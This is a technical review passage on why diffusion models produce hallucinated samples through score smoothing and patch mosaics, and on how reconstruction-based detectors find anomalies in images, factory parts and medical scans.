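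## Diffusion models that produce and restore images outside their training data

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. It can also restore an existing image after someone adds noise to it, and a detector can use the difference between the restored image and the original as an anomaly score. Generation and restoration both depend on what the network has learned about noisy inputs that fall between its training examples.

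### Adding and removing noise

In the simplest version, training adds Gaussian noise with variance t to each training input. The network receives the noisy input x and t, and learns to estimate the clean original. Many originals could have led to the same x, so the best estimate, x̂, is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x.

The score function of a diffusion model, which is not an anomaly score, is the gradient of the log density of noisy inputs. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and the clean estimate determines it:

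s(x) = (x̂ − x) / t

To generate an image, a program called the sampler starts with a large t, moves the sample along the score, lowers t slightly, and repeats until almost no noise remains.

A network that learned the exact score of its training set would produce only training examples, because the sampler would exactly reverse the addition of noise. Anything new in a diffusion model's output, whether a plausible face or a hand with six fingers, therefore comes from an error in the learned score.

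### Two training examples and the gap between them

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out one such error for a training set of two points on a line, −1 and 1. The exact clean estimate is tanh(x/t), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. When t is small, the curve is nearly a step at x = 0, where the score jumps from about −1/t to 1/t.

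Networks trained with weight decay learned a gentler version. It matches the exact score near the two points but replaces the jump with a straight line:

s(x) = δ/(1 − δ) · x/t, for x between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ

Here δ shrinks in proportion to √t. Suppose that t is 0.04, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that δ is 0.4. The straight line then runs from −0.6 to 0.6. The table shows where a sample ends up when the sampler removes the remaining noise:

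| Noisy position | Exact score | Smoothed score | End point, exact | End point, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With the smoothed score, samples in the middle move outwards too slowly to reach a training point before the noise level reaches zero. If the sampler starts from training points with this amount of noise added, about 2.3 per cent of samples end in the gap, because that is how often the noise moves a point more than two standard deviations towards the other training point.

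The smoothing arises much as straight lines between training examples do in simple networks, because small weights keep the total change of slope small. Chen proves that the smoothed score has close to the smallest total change of slope possible for a function with low training loss. Errors in the middle, between training examples, barely raise the loss because noisy training inputs rarely fall there when t is small.

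In more than one dimension, the sampler still removes the noise at right angles to the line through the two points. Only the position along the line is new, so the result is a clean sample between the two examples, not a noisy copy of one. When the training points were spaced evenly round a circle, networks trained without weight decay produced samples on nearly straight lines between neighbours, forming a polygon. On a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side lies 0.08 inside the circle with eight points and 0.02 inside with sixteen. Halving the gap between points therefore reduces this distance to about a quarter.

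The proofs cover two-layer networks and evenly spaced points on a line. Chen also found interpolation in experiments on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions, but image generators use far more complex networks.

A sample in the gap is a fault if no real data could lie there. On the circle, the sample is a good approximation to a point that the training set happened to lack. If the two points represent separate groups with nothing between them, the sample is an impossible object, usually called a hallucination. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that interpolation between groups doesn't always produce a hallucination.

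### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues looked for impossible samples from diffusion models trained on data whose rules they knew. They first trained a model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 million generated numbers, some fell between the groups, where the true density is practically zero. These became rarer with more training data or more sampling steps. When they moved the third group from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap.

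They calculated the exact score for these groups and used it in place of the network's score. No samples then fell between the groups, which shows that the network's errors had caused the samples that had appeared there. The network had learned a score that changed smoothly in places where the exact score changes abruptly. On a grid of 25 groups in the plane, the model generated samples between nearest neighbours but not between groups farther apart.

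The next test used 64 × 64 pixel images divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated images did. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background produced hands with missing or extra fingers, although the images were not blurred.

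Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation behind such an image happens in the network's internal features. The image doesn't lie halfway between two training images in pixel space, since averaging two pictures of squares would give two faint squares. When the team plotted the features in two dimensions, the images with two squares appeared between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the exact score, because a two-dimensional plot can misrepresent which points lie between others in the full feature space.

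These faults can also accumulate. When the researchers trained each new model on the previous one's output, the share of images with repeated shapes grew rapidly. With data arranged in a grid of groups, the samples had almost merged into a single group by the twentieth generation. Samples that fell in the gaps between groups had become training examples for the next model.

### Variation along the denoising path

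Each square in an impossible image can look perfectly normal, and a sixth finger can be as sharp as the other five. But the sampler also produces a clean estimate at every step on the way to the finished image. Aithal and colleagues found that these estimates usually settled for possible samples and kept changing for impossible ones. They measured the variance of the estimates over n steps:

V = (1/n) · [(x̂₁ − m)² + (x̂₂ − m)² + … + (x̂ₙ − m)²]

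where m is the average of the n estimates. They then discarded samples with a high V:

| Data | Impossible samples removed | Possible samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 groups | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

If 5 per cent of 10,000 generated shape images are impossible, the filter removes 475 of the 500 impossible images and 475 of the 9,500 possible ones. The share of impossible images falls from 5 to 0.3 per cent, but half of the discarded images were possible. The result for hands is based on 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves.

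The filter also depends on which steps it includes. For the three groups, the researchers used the last 15 of 1,000 steps. For the shapes, they used steps 850 to 700, counting down to the finished image at zero, because these images took form much earlier. They name the choice of steps as a limitation, and someone without examples of impossible images would have little to guide that choice.

Smoothing alone doesn't guarantee a high V. In Chen's example, the clean estimate in the middle region is x/(1 − δ), which stays constant as the sample moves. The sample at 0.3 keeps an estimate of 0.5 from then on, so its variance is zero, as it is for a sample that ends at a training point. The variation may come from the fresh noise that many samplers add at each step. Noise that shifts a sample by 0.03 changes the estimate by 0.05 in the middle region but has no effect on it near a training point.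 The filter may therefore work less well with samplers that add no noise.

Later work found similar instability with other methods. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes hallucinations as unstable states on the model's learned manifold, though its measure requires running the sampler several times per image. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) studies models that predict an environment's next state from its current state and an action. The distance the clean estimate moved between steps strongly predicted which of the model's predictions were false. False predictions were most common where training data were sparse, especially near the outer edge of the states the data covered. An unstable path can therefore also indicate extrapolation.

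Another approach, proposed in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025), is to correct the score itself by using its rate of change to make it steeper between groups. Sharpening to the limit would restore the exact score, and the model would then generate only copies of its training data.

### Mosaics of local patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes new images to two limits on the network instead of to smoothing. A convolutional network computes the score at each pixel from a patch of nearby pixels, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score under these limits, which moves each pixel's value towards the values at the centres of training patches that resemble its surroundings, wherever those patches appear in the training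 images. Distant parts of a generated image can therefore come from different training images.

In their simplest example, the training set contains one black and one white image, and the network processes patches of 3 × 3 pixels. In a finished image, every pixel is black or white and has the colour of the majority of its patch. An image that is half black and half white satisfies this rule, because a black pixel next to the boundary between the halves still has six black pixels in its patch of nine, but an image with a single black pixel on a white background does not. Although the training set contains only two images, the number of images that satisfy the rule grows exponentially with image size.

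Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts the individual images that trained networks produce. They gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then measured r², the share of the variation in one output that the other accounts for. On digits, clothing, small photographs and portraits, the median r² ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. The formula involves no training, but they had to set the patch size at each noise level to match the trained network.

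The agreement was weaker for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. Its median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77. A formula that could only reproduce training images scored 0.48 on the same test, so part of the agreement doesn't depend on mosaics. The network often turned a mosaic into a more coherent object, and the theory doesn't yet explain how.

The formula also reproduced trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. Late in the process, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so the score in one part of the image could not depend on how many legs were forming elsewhere. This could also explain the repeated squares and extra fingers that Aithal and colleagues attribute to interpolation between features. Their experiments with images don't distinguish between the two explanations. In the black and white example, a gap between groups can't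 be the cause, because a half-black image combines parts of the two training images instead of averaging them, much as an autoencoder can rebuild the top of one digit joined to the bottom of another.

### Restoring a noisy input

To judge an image that the diffusion model did not generate, a detector must first bring it into the denoising process. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) add noise to a test image, let a model trained on normal images remove it, and compare the result with the original. Like an autoencoder's narrow code, the noise destroys information that the network must then replace with what it learned in training. Unlike an autoencoder's latent dimension, the amount of noise can be adjusted after training.

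The refrigerated lorry shows why the amount matters. Normal temperatures again cluster around −20 °C and 4 °C with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The table gives the mean squared error of a model that has the exact score and draws at random from the normal readings that could have produced the noisy one:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Ordinary load | Thawing food at −8 °C |
|---|---|---|
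| 0.1 degrees | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 degrees | 1.9 | 123 |
| So large that nothing of the input remains | 290 | 145 |

With little noise, the model returns both readings almost unchanged. With moderate noise, it moves the thawing reading to one of the normal groups, which produces a large error. With extreme noise, it outputs a random normal reading unrelated to the input. Ordinary loads then have the higher error, because the model may turn a frozen reading into a fresh one, 24 degrees away, while the thawing reading of −8 is never much more than 12 degrees from either group.

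A real network's smoothed score reduces the reconstruction error that would reveal an unseen input, even at a good noise level. In Chen's example, the training points are at −1 and 1, and a test input at 0 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The exact score moves the input to −1 or 1, for a squared error of 1. The smoothed score leaves it near 0, with a mean squared error of about 0.11.

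Graham and colleagues use 100 noise levels instead of choosing one. At each level they measure the difference between the input and the restored image with the mean squared error of the pixels and with LPIPS, which compares the features that an existing image classifier computes for the two images. They express each of the 200 numbers in standard deviations from its average on normal images, then take the mean. With a model trained on house numbers, restored normal images stayed recognizable up to noise level 500 or 600 out of 1,000. Restored foreign images began to differ from the originals after level 100 and barely resembled them by level 400.

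The table shows the AUROC for some of the image pairs they tested. The version with one noise level uses only pixel error:

| Normal images | Foreign images | Plain autoencoder | One noise level | 100 levels, pixel error | 100 levels, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.979 |
| Portraits | House numbers | 0.027 | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 |
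| CIFAR-10 | Portraits | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.572 | 0.632 |

The full method beat the strongest earlier detector on 13 of 15 pairs, and its lowest AUROC for telling different types of medical scan apart was 0.993. But the first row shows that using many noise levels did little to remove complexity bias. With pixel error alone, the model still gave house numbers more normal scores than the photographs it had trained on. LPIPS corrected this, scoring 0.985 by itself. But LPIPS did worse than pixel error when house numbers were the normal images, detecting portraits with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.997.

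For SITN, the test on recovered noise, the researchers shrank the portraits in the third row to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The portraits were hard to detect at that size.

Restoring an image 100 times takes 5,050 runs of the network, even with a fast sampler. Using 25 restorations reduces this to 1,225 runs and lowers the AUROC by only 0.006 on average. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable when an answer within minutes is fast enough, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

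### Scores that use more of the path

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 still use several noise levels but add other measurements to the restoration error, while others use restoration error alone. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies restoration error alone to a program that learns to act from a fixed set of recorded actions, and reports that averaging over random noise levels is more robust than using a fixed level. For medical images, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes methods that skip restoration and examine the path an image follows as it turns into noise.

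*EigenScore* (2025) measures how much the possible clean originals of a noisy input vary. In Chen's example, their variance equals t times the slope of the clean estimate. With the exact score, the variance is 1 at x = 0, because −1 and 1 are equally probable originals there, and almost zero near either training point. With the smoothed score and t = 0.04, it is only 0.07 at x = 0. Smoothing therefore weakens this signal too, but the variance is still higher in the middle than near the training points.

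Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) observe in *DUO* that a diffusion model may restore images from outside its training data as well as normal ones, or better. They combine the restoration error with a measure of how sensitive the denoising network's internal features are, which remains informative when the error is misleading. They report an average AUROC about 0.06 higher than the strongest competing methods, with much less computation. The results of such comparisons can depend on how researchers resize the images, as was the case for DiffPath, an earlier detector that also uses the diffusion path.

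Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue against reducing the path to any single number. They prove that if different inputs can have the same score, at least two other input distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as normal inputs. The lorry's autoencoder, for example, produces the same errors on normal trips, trips at −8 °C and trips at 60 °C if the thermometers agree equally well on each.

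Their method, DISC, therefore keeps a list of several similarity measures at several noise levels. Jaziri and colleagues report that it detects foreign images and tabular data at least as well as the best existing detectors, and can also tell different kinds of anomaly apart. With existing detectors, the scores of flipped photographs, digits and butterflies all differed from those of normal images but overlapped heavily with one another. The proof still applies to a longer list, because it works for any set of measurements that leaves some inputs indistinguishable. But each added measurement that responds to a difference the others miss reduces the number of anomalies that can be mistaken for normal inputs.

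## Defects in factory parts and lesions in brain scans

A bottle with a chipped rim is intact almost everywhere, and a scan of a brain with a tumour shows mostly healthy tissue. Factory inspectors and radiologists therefore want to know whether there is a defect or lesion and where it is. Reconstruction suits this task because it gives an error for every pixel.

Researchers train a network only on images of intact parts or on healthy scans. Given an image showing a defect or lesion, the network should output how the part or organ would look without it. Medical researchers call this output a pseudo-healthy reconstruction. They subtract it from the scan and treat the difference as a map of the patient's anomalies, as *Unsupervised Analysis of Alzheimer's Disease Signatures using 3D Deformable Autoencoders* (2024) describes.

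### When the fault survives reconstruction

We can write a faulty image as x = h + δ, where h is the intact version and δ is the change the fault causes. An ideal network outputs h, so the difference between input and output is δ. If the network also rebuilds a share s of the fault, it outputs h + sδ, and the squared error at the fault falls to (1 − s)²δ².

Suppose a lesion raises the brightness of a pixel from 0.5 to 0.9. If the network erases the lesion and outputs 0.5, the squared error is 0.16. If it outputs 0.8, it reproduces three quarters of the increase (s = 0.75), and the squared error is only 0.01. If that network also blurs the edges of healthy structures and is wrong by 0.15 there, the squared error at those edges is 0.0225, so the error map highlights them more strongly than the lesion.

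A network might rebuild a fault because it copies whatever it receives, which is called the identity shortcut. It might also assemble the fault from local pieces that occur in normal images, or the faulty image might lie in a gap between normal ones.

### One network for fifteen products

MVTec AD, a standard test set for factory inspection, contains photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures, including bottles, screws, leather and wood. Engineers had usually trained a separate network for each product. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) trained one network on all fifteen, without labels showing which product was in each photograph.

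You et al. trained networks to rebuild features instead of pixels. A fixed image classifier turned each photograph into a 14 × 14 grid with 272 numbers at each position. They tried three common designs: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different positions. In all three, the training error kept falling while the AUROC rose to a peak and then dropped. Pictures made from the rebuilt features still showed the defects. Stopping training at the peak would have prevented the drop, but finding the peak requires labelled defects.

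You et al. explain the shortcut with a single layer that computes y = xW + b, where x is a list of features. Training can bring the error to zero by setting W to the identity matrix and b to zero, and the layer then copies its input, including any defects. The example doesn't show that training must produce this solution.

A small example shows why training on several products makes this more likely. Suppose a layer without b receives three features, and only the first is nonzero for intact bottles, only the second for intact cables and only the third for intact screws. A defective bottle has the features (1, 0, 1). If the layer trains only on bottles, it must preserve the first feature but can erase the others, and a penalty on large weights pushes it to do so. It then outputs (1, 0, 0), which differs from the input and so reveals the defect. If the layer trains on all three products, only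 the identity matrix reproduces them all perfectly, and it also reproduces the defective bottle's features, so the defect goes undetected.

The experiments are consistent with this account. When You and colleagues trained a separate fully connected network for each product, detection kept improving as the training error fell. The single network trained on all products reached a lower error but was much worse at detecting defects.

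They also compared their own detector, UniAD, with earlier ones. DRAEM learns to repair artificial defects, CutPaste trains a classifier on artificial defects, and PaDiM measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal images. The table gives the mean AUROC on MVTec AD:

| Detector | One model per product | One model for all products |
|---|---|---|
| DRAEM | 0.980 | 0.881 |
| CutPaste | 0.961 | 0.775 |
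| PaDiM | 0.955 | 0.842 |
| UniAD | 0.966 | 0.965 |

CutPaste and PaDiM also got much worse, although neither scores an image by reconstructing it. Mixing products therefore causes problems other than copying, so the drop in a detector's AUROC doesn't measure how much it copies.

UniAD limits copying in three ways. Its decoder uses queries, which are learned lists of numbers that stay the same for every photograph and determine which input features the decoder combines. Training fits these queries to normal products, so they should suit defects poorly. UniAD also hides each position and its neighbours from the attention layers, so the network has to infer each feature from more distant parts of the image. Finally, it adds noise to the features during training and trains the network to restore the clean ones.

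A transformer without queries had an AUROC of 0.695, and a single set of queries raised it to 0.876. Adding the mask to that version gave 0.961, while adding the noise instead gave 0.950. A larger mask also helped. In the full system, hiding only the position itself gave 0.946, while hiding a block of 7 × 7 positions gave 0.965. You et al. explain that when only the position itself is hidden, the network can copy from neighbouring features because they are so similar.

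### Rebuilding from stored normal patterns

An earlier remedy gives the decoder only normal material to work with. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, added a memory of N learned codes, m₁ to m_N, between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder's output z serves only to look up similar codes, and the decoder receives their weighted average:

ẑ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

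The weights are non-negative, add up to one and are larger for stored codes that resemble z. After training on images of the digit 5, a network with this memory turned a 9 into a 5 of similar shape, which produced a large error.

With enough small weights, the average could still approximate an anomaly's code. Gong and colleagues therefore set weights below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest. This prevents blends of many codes, but not necessarily of two, so the memory can still fill a gap between normal codes. If the memory for the refrigerated lorry held −20 and 4 and weighted them equally, the result would be −8, the temperature of thawing food.

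The memory improved detection modestly. When one digit was normal and the other nine were anomalies, it raised the mean AUROC from 0.962 to 0.975. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the mean AUROC rose from 0.571 to 0.609, still not far above chance. On videos of a walkway, where the anomalies included vehicles and bicycles, it rose from 0.917 to 0.941.

The plain autoencoder's 0.962 is much higher than the 0.677 that Yoon and colleagues measured when nine digits were normal and one was the anomaly. The two studies used different networks, but the difference fits the finding that more varied normal data make anomalies easier to rebuild.

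*Divide-and-Assemble* (2021) reports that earlier memory methods had not effectively improved detection on complex data such as MVTec AD. Its method stores codes for blocks of an image's features and adjusts the block size to balance good reconstruction of normal images against poor reconstruction of anomalies. This trade-off suggests that recombining normal pieces is part of the problem, because small pieces fit together in more ways than large ones, including ways that form a defect.

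### Dropout and looser targets

*Dinomaly* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the identity shortcut as a form of over-generalization, in which a network that has learned to rebuild many kinds of normal pattern can also rebuild patterns it has never seen. The paper's detector, also called Dinomaly, uses a transformer to rebuild features from the image network DINOv2.

Dropout is the main protection against the network copying its input, although engineers usually use it to help networks generalize. It randomly switches off units in the layer between encoder and decoder during training, so the decoder has to produce complete normal features from damaged ones.

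Dinomaly also uses linear attention, which takes less computation than ordinary attention and spreads its weight over the whole image. Ordinary attention often focuses on the position that the network is rebuilding, which makes copying easy. The training target is also looser, because the decoder has to match the sum of several encoder layers instead of each layer separately, and positions that it already rebuilds well have only a tenth of their usual influence on weight updates.

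*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) keeps this approach and adds further simple changes. The table compares whole-image AUROC for networks that were each trained on all the products in one dataset. VisA has 12 products and Real-IAD has 30.

| Detector | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.830 |
| Best other earlier detector | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.864 |
| Dinomaly, standard size | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.893 |
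| Dinomaly, scaled up | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Dinomaly2 | 0.999 | 0.993 | not given |

Methods have almost no room left to improve on MVTec AD, so researchers can no longer use it to tell whether a new method limits copying better, but they can still use Real-IAD. Locating a defect exactly is also harder than detecting that an image contains one. Dinomaly's pixel-level average precision, which measures the share of flagged pixels that are truly defective across all thresholds, was 0.693 on MVTec AD and 0.428 on Real-IAD.

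Some of Dinomaly's improvement over UniAD comes from better pre-trained features. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) argues that noise such as dropout does little to prevent the shortcut on complex data, including Real-IAD and a mixed set of medical images. It combines noise with a low-rank bottleneck, which lets fewer independent combinations of features through.

### Chest X-rays that autoencoders copy or blur

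Medical autoencoders usually have narrower codes than these feature networks. Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022), in *What do we learn?*, tested whether such codes make the output look healthy. They used chest X-rays, not brain scans, and trained on 8,154 healthy images. The table shows how closely each network rebuilt healthy X-rays, measured by structural similarity (1 means identical), and how well it detected two conditions:

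| Network | Similarity on healthy images | AUROC, COVID-19 | AUROC, lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial autoencoder | 0.949 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.752 | 0.448 | 0.397 |
| The same with a stronger penalty on the code | 0.613 | 0.774 | 0.696 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.649 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.826 |
| MorphAEus | 0.839 | 0.868 | 0.839 |

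The spatial autoencoder, whose code keeps the layout of the image, reproduced diseased regions and implanted medical devices. The variational autoencoder blurred the ribs, so healthy regions also had high errors. Both detected disease poorly, but for opposite reasons, which an AUROC alone would not show.

The denoising autoencoder did well because it had learned to remove artificial noise that resembled some of the disease. It failed to remove an opacity that filled almost an entire lung, because the opacity did not look like the training noise.

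Bercea and colleagues also fed photographs of celebrities to autoencoders of different depths. Shallow networks rebuilt the faces, clear evidence that they were copying their input. Deep networks turned the faces into chest X-rays, but they also lost fine detail in healthy images. The team's own method, MorphAEus, first produces a coarse healthy image and then warps it to fit the patient's anatomy. Without the warping, its AUROC for COVID-19 fell from 0.868 to 0.734. They had to restrict the warping because it could reshape healthy tissue to match a diseased structure.

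Unfamiliar inputs can sometimes be detected even when an autoencoder reconstructs them well. In a separate test, the spatial autoencoder also reconstructed other types of scan well, but its errors on them were still larger than on chest X-rays. This difference separated most of these types from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.99.

Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) found that denoising autoencoders may miss structural changes in brain scans, such as the loss of brain tissue (atrophy). Their reversed autoencoder, which generates pseudo-healthy scans, raised the AUROC for anomalies that affect the whole brain from 0.731 to 0.894 and the share of local lesions detected from 52.6 to 86.0 per cent.

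### How small the code has to be

In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) argue that a small enough latent dimension makes the identity shortcut impossible, even without special attention layers or memories. They reject the claim that the shortcut explains why reconstruction fails.

Their proof concerns the middle of the autoencoder, where one layer compresses D features to a code of d numbers and another expands the code to D features again. Copying every possible list of features requires

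W₁W₂ = I

where W₁ has D rows and d columns, W₂ has d rows and D columns, and I is the D × D identity matrix. This gives D² equations for 2Dd unknown weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution if 2Dd is smaller than D², which means d < D/2. In their network D is 1,024, so the limit is 512.

Exact copying of every input is impossible whenever d is below D, because the rank of W₁W₂, the number of independent directions it preserves, can't exceed d, while the identity matrix has rank D. But a detector can fail without copying everything, because a lesion is copied, and so missed, if it lies in the directions that the code preserves. UniAD's layers reduce the 272 numbers at each position to 256, so they can't copy every input exactly, but they can still preserve 94 per cent of the directions.

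Cai and colleagues recognize that networks below their limit also rebuild some lesions, so they add an argument about entropy, the average amount of information needed to specify an image. The code should contain all the information in a healthy image but none about the lesion. Ordinary training enforces only the first condition.

Suppose healthy scans come in 16 equally common forms, which take 4 bits to tell apart, and a lesion can appear in any of eight places, which take 3 more. A 7-bit code can record both the healthy form and the lesion's place, while a 4-bit code can record only the form. With 3 bits, two healthy forms must share each code on average, so the network can't rebuild them all correctly, and healthy patients trigger false alarms.

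Cai and colleagues tested codes of different sizes on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans, all shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The table shows the mean AUROC:

| Latent dimension | RSNA X-rays | VinDr-CXR X-rays | Brain Tumor scans | BraTS2021 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
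| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code of four numbers worked best for the X-rays, while the brain scans needed 16 or 32. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the greater variation among healthy brain scans, which also show the brain at different heights. For brain scans, a code that was too small worsened detection far more than one that was too large. With a single number, the detector for the Brain Tumor set rated most tumours as more normal than healthy tissue.

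The network did not copy images exactly, even above the limit of 512. Its errors stopped shrinking, but they remained lowest on the healthy training images, higher on new healthy images and highest on diseased ones.

### Choosing the size without labelled lesions

Finding the best size in each column required labelled test images. Reconstruction error on healthy images can't replace the labels, since on the RSNA X-rays it kept falling as the code grew towards 512 numbers, long after detection had started to get worse. Cai and colleagues hope to measure the entropy of healthy images and match the code to it, but they have no method for this yet. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical detectors, also finds that changing the code's size, or latent dimension, is the most effective way to control the code, and that researchers still use test results to choose it.

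In the table, a code of eight numbers is a rough compromise, because its AUROC is never more than 0.039 below the best in its column. The largest gap is 0.054 with 16 numbers and 0.163 with four. This applies only to small images and similar networks. Even then, the number of dimensions is only a proxy for information, because a single continuous number can in principle encode a great deal.

Choosing the size with labels also affects comparisons between methods. Cai and colleagues report that a plain autoencoder with the best size had a higher AUROC than a memory autoencoder and two other methods on all four datasets, but the competing methods all used the default size of 16 numbers. On BraTS2021, where 16 was also best for the plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder located tumours better, with a pixel-level average precision of 0.440 against the plain autoencoder's 0.332.

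The problem persists in larger clinical models. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a systematic review, reports that autoencoders for whole three-dimensional scans need careful tuning of the latent dimension. Otherwise they smooth away healthy detail or partly rebuild the anomaly. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues shifted the focus from detection performance, the traditional measure, to how well generative models learn healthy brain anatomy.

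With a diffusion model, the designer chooses a noise level instead of a code size. Graham and colleagues' diffusion detector distinguished types of medical scan almost perfectly, but this is easier than finding a small lesion, because a scan of another organ differs from a brain scan almost everywhere.

### Copying, recombination or gap filling

Copying probably causes much of the failure in factory networks without a narrow code. Nearly all the feature information can pass through these networks, and hiding the area around each position greatly improves detection. But copying and recombination can be hard to tell apart. In the example with bottles, cables and screws, the defective bottle contains a feature that is normal for screws, and a linear layer that can freely combine the features of all three products also copies every input.

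Exact copying can't explain why detection was close to chance on the chest X-rays in VinDr-CXR, because a code of 128 numbers is far below Cai and colleagues' limit. Recombination is a plausible cause, since Gong and colleagues note that anomalies may share local patterns, such as edges, with normal images. Large errors on healthy detail could also lower the AUROC, even if the network erased every lesion.

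Gap filling has the least direct evidence. A scratched part rarely looks like something halfway between two intact ones. Gap filling is more plausible for changes in size, such as atrophy, because healthy brains also vary in volume. But a shrunken brain in a younger patient may match the healthy brain of someone older. If the training data include older people, the scan doesn't lie in a gap, and the network would need the patient's age to identify the scan as abnormal.

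The share s of a fault that survives reconstruction could separate these causes. It is measurable if researchers add an artificial fault δ to an intact image h, so that they know both. Let x̂ be the reconstruction of the faulty image and ĥ that of the intact one. Then, summing over the pixels,

s = Σ(x̂ − ĥ)·δ / Σδ²

A value of 1 means that the whole fault survives, and 0 means that the network erases it. The three causes predict different results for different artificial faults:

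| Artificial fault | Copying | Recombination | Gap filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture found in no normal image | High s | Low s | Low s |
| Normal patch in the wrong place | High s | High s | Low s |
| Structure of a size left out of training, between two normal sizes | High s | Depends on the available parts | High s |

The faults would need similar brightness and detail, because a smooth patch is easier to rebuild than a detailed one, whatever its position. The celebrity photographs are an extreme test of the first row, and Yoon and colleagues' joined halves of digits resemble the second. To test the third, researchers would have to remove a range of sizes from the training scans, as Batson and colleagues did with a range of masses in their particle collisions.
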